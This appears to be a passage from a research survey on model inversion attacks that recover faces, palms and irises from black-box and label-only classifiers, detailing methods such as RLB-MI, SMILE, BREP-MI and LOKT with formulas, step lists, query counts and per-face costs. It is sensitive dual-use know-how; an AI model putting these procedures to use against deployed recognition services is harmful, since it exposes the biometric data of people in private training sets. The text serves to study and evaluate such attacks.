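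### An agent that learns where to look

MIRROR uses each score only to rank one face against others. RLB-MI, the attack introduced in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2023), trains a network on the scores to learn which parts of the latent space produce high-scoring faces. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards.

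The state s is a latent vector, which starts out random. The action a is another latent vector of the same size, a destination towards which the state moves:

$$s' = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,a$$

Han and colleagues had the agent choose destinations because an agent that picks small steps explores too little of such a large space and fails to converge. The number α sets how much of the random starting point is kept. A high α leads the agent to find many different faces for the same person, while an α of zero lets it concentrate on finding the single best one.

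The reward comes from the target model's scores. If T_y is the score for the chosen person y, the reward is

$$R = 2\log T_y(G(s')) + 2\log T_y(G(a)) + 8\log \max\Bigl\{\varepsilon,\; T_y(G(s')) - \max_{i \neq y} T_i(G(s'))\Bigr\}$$

where ε is 10⁻⁷. The first two terms reward a high score for the new state and for the destination. The third, which has the most weight, rewards a wide lead over the next most likely person. Suppose that the new state and the destination give the same face. If the chosen person scores 0.5 and the closest rival 0.3, the reward is about −15.6. If they score 0.9 and 0.05, it is −1.7. Whenever somebody else scores higher, the third term alone is −129.

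That last case is common early in the search when the classifier covers thousands of people, because almost every face looks more like someone other than the target. The third term then stays at its floor, and the agent can learn only from the first two terms, which have much less weight.

The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains one network to propose actions and another to predict their rewards. It stores past attempts and reuses them in training, so the attacker learns more from each query. Han and colleagues trained a new agent for each person, running 40,000 episodes each time.

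In the main settings, each episode has one step and α is zero, so the new state is identical to the action. The agent therefore doesn't move through the latent space step by step. It receives a random vector, proposes a latent vector, gets a reward and adjusts. The two images it sends to the target model are also identical, so sending only one could halve the usual 80,000 queries per person.

*PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) keeps this transition rule but uses a different learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. The reward now depends only on the target model's top label. The agent earns 2 points if the state's image gets the right label, 2 if the action's image does, and, to encourage exploration, 8β if the two labels differ. If β is greater than 0.25, the agent earns more when only one image gets the right label than when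 both do.

Shou reports that PPO-MI recovered 79.7% of the faces from a CelebA classifier, compared with 76.3% for RLB-MI, and needed half as many queries. The evidence for the lower query count is weak, because a table in the paper lists 20,000 queries while the text mentions 40,000 episodes. Each step classifies two images, so 40,000 episodes would take at least 80,000 queries, the same as RLB-MI.

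### The surrogate returns

GAMIN's surrogate started from nothing and learned mainly from noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, bring the surrogate back with a public face generator behind it. Their attack, SMILE, also starts from a face classifier that somebody else has already trained on different people. It has two phases. The first happens once per target model:

1. The attacker generates 2,500 random faces, sends them to the target model and records all the scores.
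2. The attacker takes the ready-made classifier and freezes everything except its end. Three new endings, which share the frozen part, replace the old one. Each has as many outputs as the target model has classes.
3. The three endings learn to match the target model's scores on the 2,500 faces. The surrogate's answer is their average.

The second phase happens once per person:

4. The attacker runs MIRROR's white-box search on the surrogate, which costs no queries.
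5. Starting from the face this produces, the attacker searches for a better one with about 1,000 queries to the real target model.

Freezing is necessary because 2,500 examples are too few to retrain a whole network. In one test, a basic surrogate recognised 2.6% of real photographs of the private people when only its final layer was retrained, but 0.4% when every layer was retrained.

Li and colleagues used an automatic selector to choose the search method for the last step. It picked a simple evolutionary method, which keeps the best latent vector so far, tries a random variation, and switches if the variation scores higher. The clipping limit in this step is 1.7 standard deviations instead of 1, so the search can reach less typical faces.

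SMILE uses the surrogate only to find a starting point and then tests every change on the target model, a check that GAMIN lacked.

### Most of the people get no faces

The first phase has a problem with faces that it did not have with digits. Li and colleagues sent 20,000 random faces from a generator trained on CelebA to a classifier that recognises 8,631 people. Of those people, 65.9% were never the top match, while only 9% were the top match for five or more faces. If each face had been matched to a person at random, about 10% would never have been the top match. They suggest that the matches are uneven because the generator's combinations of facial features overlap with those of only some of the people.

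Sending the classifier 40,000 faces instead of 20,000 only slightly reduced the share of people with no matching face, and people who already had many matches got more. Generating the faces with a model trained on FFHQ, a more varied collection, worked better, leaving 53.8% of people without a match. A stronger generator trained on the same pictures made little difference.

SMILE uses only 2,500 faces, and 88% of the 8,631 people are not the top match for any face. Most of this gap is unavoidable because each face has only one top match, so 2,500 faces can cover at most 29% of the people. The attack can still work for the others because the target model scores each face against everyone, and the lower scores indicate how much the face resembles people other than its top match.

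Li and colleagues used several methods from long-tailed learning, the study of training data in which a few classes have most of the examples. They train the surrogate mainly to match all the scores, and add a smaller term that trains it on the top label, which helps with people who have many face images. Another term pushes the outputs of the three endings away from their average, so that the endings don't all make the same mistakes.

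The last remedy weights the faces. Let n be the number of times a person appears among the ten highest scores, counted over all 2,500 faces. That person's weight is

$$\frac{1 - 0.9}{1 - 0.9^{\,n+1}}$$

and each face takes the weight of its top match. If the person appears only once, the weight is 0.53. It falls to 0.15 after ten appearances and never goes below 0.1. A face that matches a rarely seen person can therefore count about five times as much as one that matches a person who turns up constantly.

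Together these changes raised the surrogate's accuracy on real photographs from 2.6% to 8.9% with the CelebA generator, and from 6.8% to 20.5% with the FFHQ generator. Even 8.9% is good enough for SMILE, though such a surrogate would be nearly useless as a replacement for the target model, because the second phase needs only a face that is closer to the right person than a random face is.

Li and colleagues also trained a surrogate on the target model's scores for 2,500 of the private photographs themselves. It recognised only 8.2% of test photographs, fewer than a surrogate trained on generated faces from either source. As with the inverse network of Yang and colleagues, the likely reason is that the target model gives nearly all of its score for a training photograph to one person. It spreads its score for an unfamiliar face over many people, so each query with such a face gives the surrogate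 information about all of them. With 10,000 queries, the surrogate trained on private photographs did as well as the one trained on FFHQ faces.

### Results on 49 people

Earlier attacks mostly targeted classifiers that recognised 50 to 1,000 people from 64-by-64-pixel images, and used generators trained on photos of other people from the same collection. Li and colleagues call this setup unrealistically easy. They attacked classifiers downloaded from the internet, which recognise thousands of people from larger images, and used generators trained on different collections.

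The table shows the attack accuracy for three of these classifiers. SMILE uses an InceptionV1 surrogate in every row. The last column shows the better of two white-box attacks.

| Target model | Generator's training data | MIRROR | RLB-MI | SMILE | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 2,622 people | CelebA | 59% | 71% | 71% | 98% |
| VGG16, 2,622 people | FFHQ | 59% | 67% | 81% | 100% |
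| ResNet50, 8,631 people | CelebA | 24% | 43% | 44% | 100% |
| ResNet50, 8,631 people | FFHQ | 45% | 63% | 69% | 98% |
| SphereFace, 10,575 people | CelebA | 16% | 0% | 39% | 61% |
| SphereFace, 10,575 people | FFHQ | 22% | 16% | 48% | 73% |

Each score is based on the first 49 people in each collection, so one person changes it by about two percentage points. On ResNet50 with the CelebA generator, SMILE and RLB-MI are effectively tied. RLB-MI recovered 21 of the 49 faces, and SMILE averaged just under 22 over three runs. With a surrogate of a different design, SMILE's result fell to 39%. In this setting, SMILE's only advantage is that it uses fewer queries.

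RLB-MI failed completely against SphereFace with one generator and almost completely with the other. The reward may explain this, because its most heavily weighted term stays at its minimum until the chosen person scores higher than 10,574 others. SMILE starts from a face that the surrogate already assigns to that person, so its search begins closer to the target.

Some of RLB-MI's successes are also doubtful. Li and colleagues found that some were badly distorted faces that the second classifier still accepted. They saw this most on the smaller VGG classifiers.

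SMILE's best result was 90%, against an InceptionV1 classifier of the same 8,631 people with the FFHQ generator. In that test, the surrogate had the same architecture as the target model but was trained on photographs of different people. An attacker who does not know the target's architecture might do better or worse. With a surrogate of a different architecture, SMILE reached 80%.

The query attacks still trail the white-box attacks most on ResNet50 with the CelebA generator, where one white-box attack recovered all 49 faces and the query attacks missed more than half. That white-box attack used the same kind of public generator and differed mainly in having the gradient, so the classifier had learned enough about all 49 people to make their faces recoverable.

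### What a face costs

Li and colleagues compare the attacks by the number of queries each needs. MIRROR first samples 100,000 faces, which it can reuse for everyone, and then spends 20,000 queries per person. RLB-MI has no shared phase and trains a new agent each time, at 80,000 queries. SMILE spends 2,500 queries once and 1,000 per person. For N people, the totals are

$$\text{MIRROR: } 100{,}000 + 20{,}000N \qquad \text{RLB-MI: } 80{,}000N \qquad \text{SMILE: } 2{,}500 + 1{,}000N$$

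RLB-MI is cheaper than MIRROR for a single victim, but from two victims on MIRROR is cheaper.

The table assumes a price of $0.001 per query. Commercial face recognition services charge at least that much, according to Li and colleagues. The last column divides the cost of fifty attempts by the number that should succeed, given the accuracies for ResNet50 with the CelebA generator.

| Attack | Queries for one person | Price | Queries for fifty people | Price | Price per successful face |
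|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE | 3,500 | $3.50 | 52,500 | $52.50 | $2.40 |
| RLB-MI | 80,000 | $80 | 4,000,000 | $4,000 | $187 |
| MIRROR | 120,000 | $120 | 1,100,000 | $1,100 | $90 |

GAMIN's average of 320,000 queries would cost $320 for one handwritten digit, or $3,200 for all ten. Using GAMIN's full query budget would cost $1,280 per digit. For $320, an attacker could use SMILE on about 317 faces. The comparison slightly favors SMILE, because its attacker starts with a trained face generator and a trained face classifier, while GAMIN's starts with neither.

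At 70 milliseconds a query, SMILE takes about four minutes of querying for one person, RLB-MI an hour and a half, and MIRROR two hours and twenty minutes.

One passage of *From Head to Tail* gives 2,500 queries for the refinement instead of 1,000. That would raise SMILE's total to 5,000 queries for one person and 127,500 for fifty, still far below the other two. Li and colleagues got more accurate results when they increased the first phase to 5,000 or 10,000 faces, or doubled the refinement to 2,000 queries.

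Detection may be a bigger obstacle for the attacker than money. When a search closes in on one person, it sends the service thousands of nearly identical faces, and Li and colleagues point out that a provider can easily notice this and cut the attacker off. SMILE reduces these near-identical queries to about 1,000 per person. Its first phase looks more like ordinary use, since the 2,500 faces are all different, but it needs the complete list of scores. A service that returned only the five best matches would withhold the low scores from which the surrogate learns about most people.

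### Newer figures, and other parts of the body

*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) provides more recent numbers for an attack that uses confidence scores. Liu and Zhu studied whether compressing a classifier makes it harder to invert. They first measured how vulnerable the uncompressed classifiers were, using a reinforcement-learning attack of the same kind as RLB-MI. They counted a recovery only if both the target model and an independent classifier recognised the intended person.

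By this test, the attack recovered 57.9% of identities from a ResNet-50 classifier of 530 people. The public pictures came from CelebA, a different collection from the private one. The recovery rate is higher than RLB-MI's 43% in the SMILE tests, but the classifier had to distinguish only a sixteenth as many people.

Liu and Zhu also attacked classifiers of palm prints and irises, where each class is again one person. Using public pictures of other people's palms or eyes, they recovered 54% of 50 palms and 90.7% of 150 irises. The face, palm and iris tests differed in the number of people and the supply of public pictures, so the results do not prove that irises are inherently easier to recover. They do show that the threat extends to features that people cannot change and that some systems use to grant access.

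### Recovering faces from embeddings

The attacks so far target classifiers with a fixed list of people. Many commercial services instead convert each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, and compare embeddings to decide whether two pictures show the same person. The operator can enrol somebody new without retraining the network. A face that an attacker recovers from such a system belongs to an enrolled user, who was probably not in the training data, so recovering it is related to class inversion but is a different task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DiffMI* that attacks on fixed-list classifiers are a poor match for real deployments for this reason. Prices taken from commercial face services are therefore only a rough guide to what inverting a classifier would cost.

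In DiffMI, the attacker starts with a stolen embedding and a diffusion model already trained to generate faces. The attacker adjusts the model's starting noise until the generated face has nearly the same embedding. Wang and colleagues report success rates between 84% and 93% against systems designed to resist inversion.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, assume that the attacker sees only how similar each submitted picture is to an enrolled person. The attacker builds a face from 1,024 standard components, computed from public photographs, and adjusts the mixture. Each adjustment takes two queries, one on either side of the current mixture. Recovering a face takes about 40,000 queries, which would cost $40 at the same price. In a standard test, the researchers then replaced one photograph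 in each matching pair with a recovered face. A second recognition system, which the attacker had never queried, judged 92% of the pairs correctly, compared with 99% when all the photographs were real.

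## What can be recovered when the model returns only a label?

The attacks on large face classifiers compare confidence scores, but many services return only the top label. Suppose a generated face is labeled "Anna" with a score of 0.30, and a small change to its latent vector raises the score to 0.32. An attacker who sees the scores knows to keep going in that direction, but one who sees only labels gets "Anna" both times, and would get the same answer at 0.99. If the face is outside Anna's class, the attacker gets somebody else's name, whether Anna came second or last. The label changes only at the decision boundary, where two classes meet, so small changes elsewhere don't show the attacker which direction to take.

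A label still shows which side of the decision boundary an image is on. By sending many variations of an image, the attacker can estimate its distance from the boundary, and a classifier is usually more confident about images far from it. Two attacks from 2022 use this distance. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) converts the estimated distance into artificial confidence scores, then trains an inverse network on them, much as Yang and colleagues did with real scores. The other attack, BREP-MI, searches for the image farthest from the boundary.

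### Moving away from the boundary

Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, start with a GAN trained on public faces. They search for a latent vector z with a large margin, the gap between the score for the chosen class c and the highest score for any other class:

$$M(z) = f_c(G(z)) - \max_{i \neq c} f_i(G(z))$$

The attacker cannot see M, but the label reveals whether it is positive. Let Φ(z) be 0 if the target model labels G(z) as c, and −1 if it gives any other label. The attack then works as follows:

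1. The attacker draws random latent vectors until the target model labels one of the images as c. This image rarely looks much like the person.
2. The attacker picks 32 random points on a sphere of radius R around z, starting with R = 2, and gets a label for each.
3. If any of the points are outside the class, the attacker moves z away from them. With N points and random directions u₁ to u_N, each of length 1, the move is

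$$z \leftarrow z + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(z + R u_n)\,u_n$$

4. If the move takes z itself out of the class, the attacker cancels it and draws new points.
5. If all 32 points are inside the class, the attacker saves z and makes the radius 1.3 times larger.
6. The attack ends after 1,000 rounds without a sphere that fits, and returns the last saved z.

The step size α is a third of the radius, up to a maximum of 3.

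Suppose the latent vector has only two numbers and Anna's class is a square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (10, 10). The search starts at (1.2, 5), close to the left edge. For simplicity, the attacker tests four fixed directions instead of 32 random ones. With a radius of 2, the points above, below and to the right are inside the square, but the left one, at (−0.8, 5), is outside. Its direction is (−1, 0), so the sum in the formula is (1, 0). Multiplying by α = 0.67 and dividing by 4 moves the search point 0.17 to the right.

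After five such moves, z is at (2.03, 5) and all four points are inside. The radius then grows to 2.6, which puts the left point outside again. Three moves bring it back inside, and three more do the same at each of the next two radii, 3.38 and 4.39, leaving z at (4.63, 5). At a radius of 5.71, all four points are outside, so their directions cancel and z does not move. The attack returns (4.63, 5), close to the centre of the square, without locating any of its edges.

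Kahla and colleagues proved that if the margin is a linear function of z, the average direction approaches the true gradient as the radius grows. If the boundary is curved, a very large sphere crosses parts of it that have little to do with the local slope, so increasing the radius helps only up to a point, which the attacker can't identify.

### Results and costs of BREP-MI

The main target was a classifier of 1,000 people from CelebA, and the GAN was trained on other people from the same collection. The attack recovered faces for 300 of the 1,000. A second classifier assigned 75.7% of these faces to the right person. The table shows how this share changed as the spheres grew.

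| Radius | People for whom a sphere of this size fitted | Average rounds to reach it | Recovered faces assigned to the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 37 | 23% |
| 4.39 | 100% | 157 | 56% |
| 7.43 | 100% | 336 | 72% |
| 12.55 | 71% | 747 | 80% |
| 16.31 | 20% | 940 | 70% |

The first rows cover the same 300 people, so they show that moving away from the boundary improves the likeness. The drop in the last row is harder to interpret because that row covers only 61 people, who may have been harder to recover for other reasons. In the conference version of the paper, Kahla and colleagues say that the radii in their experiments were too small for the curved boundary to cause errors.

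BREP-MI did better than two attacks that used more information. The white-box attack from *The Secret Revealer* recovered 32% of the same faces, and the inverse network of Yang and colleagues, which uses scores, recovered 1.7%. The newer white-box attack KED-MI reached 82%. Kahla and colleagues suggest that *The Secret Revealer*'s search can end on a narrow peak, where one image scores highly but its neighbours do not. BREP-MI avoids such peaks because it accepts only images whose neighbours also get the right label.

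BREP-MI was also tested on handwritten digits. The GAN learned from the digits 5 to 9, and the target model recognised 0 to 4. The attack succeeded on four of the five target digits. The search for 0 began with an image that looked like a 6 and gradually turned it into something closer to a 0.

Kahla and colleagues report that the attack takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. This matches the number needed to reach radii of 7.43 and 9.65 at 32 queries a round, but it leaves out the 1,000 failed rounds at the end, which the attacker needs to learn that no larger sphere fits. Those rounds take at least 32,000 more queries. A later team counted 17.98 million queries for the CelebA attack. If this covers the same 300 people, it is about 60,000 queries each, or $60 at the earlier price of $0.001 a query. Wang and colleagues cite a more recent label-only attack designed for limited queries,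 which uses "adaptive boundary exclusion".

### Training a stand-in from labels

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) presents LOKT, an attack that uses the target model's labels to train surrogate models and then runs a white-box attack on the surrogates.

A straightforward way to train a surrogate is to have the target model label public faces and train on the results. When Nguyen and colleagues did this, a white-box attack on the surrogate recovered only 5.9% of the faces. Some people in the private training data resemble few of the public faces, so the surrogate had hardly any examples of them. Balancing the classes with altered copies of the pictures raised the figure to 9.6%.

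LOKT generates the examples instead, with a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a person's label as well as a latent vector. The discriminator has two outputs. One estimates whether an image is a real photograph, and the other, a classifier C, predicts which private person it shows. For a requested person y, the generator makes an image x = G(z, y), and the target model returns a label T(x). The losses for C and G are

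$$L_C = -1.5\log C(x)_{T(x)} \qquad\qquad L_G = \log P(\text{fake} \mid x) - 1.5\log C(x)_y$$

Suppose the attacker requests Anna and the generator draws a face that the target model labels as Ben. LOKT trains C to label this face as Ben, whereas an ordinary conditional GAN would train C to label it as Anna. The generator then uses C's gradient to make faces closer to Anna. At first, the requested and returned labels almost never agree, but they agree more often as training goes on. The generator therefore gradually supplies examples of people whom the public photographs covered poorly. The same white-box attack as in the first test gave 42.1% with the surrogate trained this way.

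GAMIN's generator also learns through a surrogate, but that surrogate must both imitate the target model and oppose the generator, and these two jobs conflict. LOKT separates them. C learns to agree with the target model on generated images instead of noise, while the real-or-fake output opposes the generator using public photographs, which GAMIN's attacker does not have. LOKT can then do with labels alone what GAMIN attempted with full scores, and it uses one generator for all the people.

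The strongest version of LOKT generates 500,000 more images, 500 per person, and has the target model label them. It trains three larger surrogates on these labeled images and runs PLG-MI, the attack used on chest X-rays, against all three together. The attack uses the GAN's generator instead of the one PLG-MI would normally train.

A surrogate trained only on labels can tell a good likeness of Anna from a poor one, even though both come with the same label. Nguyen and colleagues found that images scoring above 0.9 on the surrogate usually scored highly on the target model too. They attribute this to neural networks first learning simple patterns that many examples share, so the surrogate soon becomes confident about typical faces of Anna and takes longer to fit the odd ones. The target model also scores these typical faces highly.

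### LOKT's results

The table compares the attacks on classifiers with the same design. The white-box column shows PLG-MI with full access to the target model.

| Private people | Public pictures | BREP-MI | LOKT | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from CelebA | CelebA | 73.9% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 from CelebA | FFHQ | 43.0% | 62.1% | 95.0% |
| 200 from FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 40.2% | 58.6% | 92.5% |
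| 50 from PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 55.6% | 80.0% | 99.6% |
| 50 from PubFig83 | FFHQ | 72.8% | 94.4% | 100% |

With well-matched public pictures, the attacker did only five points worse on CelebA when the scores and weights were hidden. With FFHQ pictures the gap was 33 points, so labels alone are a poorer substitute when the public faces differ in kind from the private ones. On PubFig83 the gap was reversed because the public part of the dataset contains only 33 people, too few for a generator to learn how faces vary. When people compared the two attacks' recoveries with real photographs, they preferred LOKT's 64% of the time.

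The labels of generated faces seem to matter more than copying the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a surrogate with an existing extraction method for label-only access. Attacking that surrogate recovered 67.1% of the CelebA faces, compared with 92.8% for a LOKT surrogate of the same design.

LOKT needed 12.66 million queries on CelebA, 30% fewer than BREP-MI. But nearly all of them go into training the GAN, so the attacker must make them even to recover one face. BREP-MI uses 60,000 queries per person, so it needs fewer than LOKT for up to about 210 people and more beyond that. A single face would cost about $60 with BREP-MI and over $12,000 with LOKT.

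### A diffusion model, and an independent test

*Unstoppable Attack* (2023) uses a diffusion model in place of the GAN. The attacker labels public pictures with the target model and trains the diffusion model to generate a picture from noise and a label. To recover a person, the attacker runs the diffusion model with that person's label, without any search. This is simple, but the diffusion model's only training data for each person is public pictures that the target model misclassified as them. The same kind of data worked badly in LOKT's first test.

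The simplest approach skips training the generator. In the label-only version of *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, the attacker produces images with a ready-made generator, has the target model label them, and picks one at random from those given each label. This gives a fair example of a class such as "dog", but for a face classifier it gives a picture of somebody whom the model confuses with the victim.

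Liu and Zhu also ran the label-only attacks on their face, palm and iris classifiers. An attack again counted as a success only if both the target model and an independent classifier recognised the person. BREP-MI had 100,000 queries per person, plus those for finding a starting point.

| Target model | BREP-MI, labels only | Reinforcement learning, with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 530 people | 52.1% | 57.9% |
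| Palms, 50 people | 20.0% | 54.0% |
| Irises, 150 people | 66.0% | 90.7% |

Hiding the scores made little difference for faces but cut recoveries by more than half for palms. Liu and Zhu suggest that palms may be difficult because the generator must be able to draw the particular lines that identify a person.

Their results for palm classifiers compressed to 4 bits per weight show a weakness of BREP-MI. The target model assigned at least 90% of BREP-MI's images to the right person, but the independent classifier, which was 96% accurate on real palms, agreed on at most 24%. Most of the images were therefore fooling images. A large sphere shows only that the target model's label is stable around an image, which may still look nothing like the person's palm.

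LOKT did much worse than in its own paper. In the tests that compared variants of the compression method on 4-bit palm and iris classifiers, it recovered 3% to 10% of identities, while BREP-MI recovered 10% to 63%. One possible reason is that LOKT has to train a conditional GAN for each target, and here it had only 4,682 public palm images or 17,000 iris images, at more than three times the width and height of the faces in the original experiments. Liu and Zhu tried the diffusion attack on palms because the other two attacks had done poorly there, but it also had little success.

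### Thousands of people

These label-only attacks all need images that the target model already assigns to the victim. BREP-MI needs one to start from, and the others need several to train on. Such images are easy to find when the classifier covers 50 people and can still be found when it covers 1,000. Li and colleagues explain in an appendix to the SMILE paper why the search fails with 8,631 people. After 40,000 random faces, more than half of the people had never been the top match, and without the other scores the attacker learns nothing about them.

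This argument is mainly about the number of queries. LOKT sent its target model 300 times as many images, and its generator learns to produce images of the people who are missing. It might eventually cover most of the 8,631 people, but its tests included only 1,000.

Li and colleagues propose that the attacker instead try to expose as many people as possible with few queries, whoever they are. They ranked everyone by how many of 2,500 random faces the target model assigned to them, once with a CelebA generator and once with an FFHQ generator. The two lists of the top 300 had 47 people in common, where chance would give about 10. These people are therefore easier to reach than others, even with different generators.

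The attacker trains SMILE's surrogate on the labels the target returned for the 2,500 faces, then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate, aimed at the people to whom the target assigned the most faces. The attacker doesn't use any queries to refine the result. When the target was a ResNet50 classifier, a second classifier assigned 22% of the recovered faces to the right person with the CelebA generator and 24% with the FFHQ generator. When the target was an InceptionV1 classifier, the share with the FFHQ generator was 39%, and it rose to 55% with 20,000 faces instead of 2,500.

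The percentages fit a test of 49 people, so 22% is 11 faces for $2.50, or about 23 cents each. SMILE costs ten times as much per successful face when it uses the model's scores to attack fifty chosen people. An attacker with only labels cannot choose the victims, so the label-only attack is of little use against a lock that recognises one particular face.

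## How can one tell whether a recovered image is a real recovery?

Most of the success rates for face attacks are attack accuracies, which are measured with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs as the target model. A high attack accuracy does not guarantee that a recovered face looks like the real person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) used a multimodal language model, which takes pictures as well as text, to compare recovered faces with real photographs. Only 28% of the faces from an attack with 91% accuracy passed this comparison.

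Researchers also disagree about what counts as a recovery. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed data reconstruction attacks in *SoK* and found no agreed definition or measures. Class inversion aims at a likeness of the person, while other attacks aim at particular training photographs. A face that anybody would recognise as Anna may match none of her photographs in the training data.

### Comparing pictures with pictures

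The simplest measures compare pixels. Mean squared error averages the squared differences in brightness, and peak signal-to-noise ratio puts the same error on a logarithmic scale. Structural similarity, which Azhar and colleagues used for medical images, is also common. All three penalise a good likeness in the wrong pose, and squared error also rewards blur. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in half of Anna's photographs and white (1) in the other half. A grey pixel (0.5) has a squared error of 0.25 against every photograph, while a black or white pixel averages 0.5 because its error is 0 against half of them and 1 against the rest.

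Feature distance compares a neural network's internal representations of the two pictures. It allows for some changes of pose and lighting, but the distance depends on the network used and may be larger with another.

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares two whole collections. A standard network turns every picture into a list of features. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, with p for the private pictures and r for the recovered ones, then

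$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_p - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_p + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_p \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

A low value means that the collections look alike overall, but the value doesn't depend on whether each recovered face belongs to the right person. An attack that returned Ben's face for Anna and Anna's for Ben would score as well as one that got both right.

Wen and colleagues ran ten attacks and compared the measures with how the recovered images looked to them. The table shows five of these attacks, all against a classifier trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs.

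| Attack | What the images look like | FID (lower is better) | Structural similarity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2015 search over pixels | Poor | 337 | 0.02 |
| DeepDream, the same search with a preference for smooth images | Poor | 370 | 0.35 |
| DeepInversion, which also matches statistics stored in the classifier | Some show very little | 235 | 0.15 |
| The inverse network of Yang and colleagues | Clearly faces | 358 | 0.33 |
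| PLG-MI | Among the best of the ten | 85 | 0.16 |

DeepDream's poor images score highest on structural similarity, twice as high as PLG-MI's. PLG-MI correctly ranks first on FID, but DeepInversion ranks above the inverse network, whose pictures are at least recognisable as faces.

Some researchers instead train a new classifier on the recovered images and test it on real ones. High accuracy on this test does not show that the recovered images resemble the private data, because data-free extraction can train an accurate copy of the target model on generated images that look nothing like that data.

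### Why attacks produce fooling images

Attack accuracy became the standard measure because it tests identity directly. The evaluation classifier has a different design from the target model, so it should reject images that exploit quirks found only in the target. In Liu and Zhu's tests, an evaluation classifier rejected most of the palm images that BREP-MI had found. But Wen and colleagues used the 2015 search to make images that resembled random noise, and an evaluation classifier assigned them to the intended classes with scores above 0.9.

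An attack that maximises a classifier's score for a class tends to find fooling images, which score highly without resembling the class. Softmax scores always add up to 1, so the classifier has to assign even a picture unlike any in its training data to some class.

Suppose a classifier separates Anna from Ben by a single feature x, which is about 2 in photographs of Anna and about −2 in photographs of Ben. The score for Anna is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A typical photograph of her scores 0.88, while an image with x = 10, far above the value in any photograph of her, scores 0.99995. An attacker who keeps raising the score therefore moves beyond the values of x found in her photographs. A real classifier uses thousands of features, including faint patterns that people cannot see.

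A generator trained on faces rules out images that look like static, but the attack may still return an image that fools the classifier, such as a distorted face or a convincing picture of a stranger.

Ho and colleagues point out that such images meet the definition of a Type I adversarial example. The more familiar kind, with small changes that make a classifier err, is Type II. In Type I, the picture is completely different to a person, but the classifier's answer stays the same. If T is the target model, E the second classifier, y the intended person and O an ideal judge of likeness, a recovered image x inflates attack accuracy when

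$$T(x) = y, \qquad E(x) = y, \qquad O(x) \neq y$$

E often shares T's mistake because it learned the same task from the same photographs and so probably relies on many of the same features. Earlier research had found that adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on similar data, even when their designs differ.

### Judging the attacks again

Ho and colleagues re-evaluated 26 set-ups, each combining an attack, a target model, and sets of private and public images. The version published in the CVPR 2026 Findings reports 27. The attacks were KED-MI, PLG-MI, PPA, IF-GMI and LOMMA, all of which use the target model's gradients. Four of the 26 set-ups included a defence.

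The researchers showed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each recovered face beside four real photographs of the intended person and asked whether they showed the same individual. They told Gemini to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses. Judging all 71,880 images cost about $21.

The table gives eight of the set-ups. Its last column is the second classifier's false-positive rate, the share of the images Gemini rejected that it accepted.

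| Attack | Private pictures | Public pictures | Attack accuracy | Confirmed by Gemini | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91% | 28% | 90% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 96% | 34% | 95% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Artworks of faces | 73% | 2% | 72% |
| PPA | Dog breeds | Animal faces | 82% | 35% | 77% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 89% | 48% | 88% |
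| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA | 90% | 80% | 91% |
| KED-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 73% | 70% | 70% |

In the first row, Gemini rejected 72% of the faces, and the second classifier accepted 90% of those. It also accepted 95% of the 28% that Gemini confirmed. Together these give the attack accuracy:

$$0.90 \times 0.72 + 0.95 \times 0.28 \approx 0.91$$

Gemini confirmed 28% of all the faces and 29% of those the second classifier accepted, so the second classifier's acceptance gives almost no information about whether Gemini will confirm a face.

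Gemini and the second classifier often disagree about individual faces even where their totals are close. In the KED-MI row, the totals are only four points apart, but the second classifier accepted 70% of the faces that Gemini rejected and 75% of those Gemini confirmed.

Attack accuracy can also rank attacks wrongly. PPA's attack accuracy was 12 points lower against a MaxViT classifier than against the ResNet18 classifier in the first row, but slightly more of the MaxViT faces passed Gemini's evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced LOMMA in *Re-Thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* and reported the first attack accuracy above 90% on CelebA. In the table, LOMMA has an attack accuracy one point lower than PPA's but does much better in Gemini's evaluation.

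The paper's claim that true success never reaches 80% is slightly too strong. Across three evaluation runs, Gemini confirmed an average of 80.7% for the LOMMA set-up in the table.

### Can the language model be trusted?

The result depends on how well Gemini does this task, because near-random answers would also be unrelated to the second classifier's. Gemini does well on real photographs, recognising about 94% of matching pairs and wrongly accepting 8% of non-matching pairs from CelebA and 4% from FaceScrub.

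Recovered faces are harder to judge. In the paper's supplement, four people looked at each of 300 recovered images from ten set-ups, and the researchers kept the 215 images on which at least three of the four agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected. Another table in the supplement gives false-positive rates against human judgement of 15% for Gemini and 44% for the second classifier. The supplement does not explain why the two figures for Gemini differ, but by either one Gemini agrees with people much better than the second classifier does.

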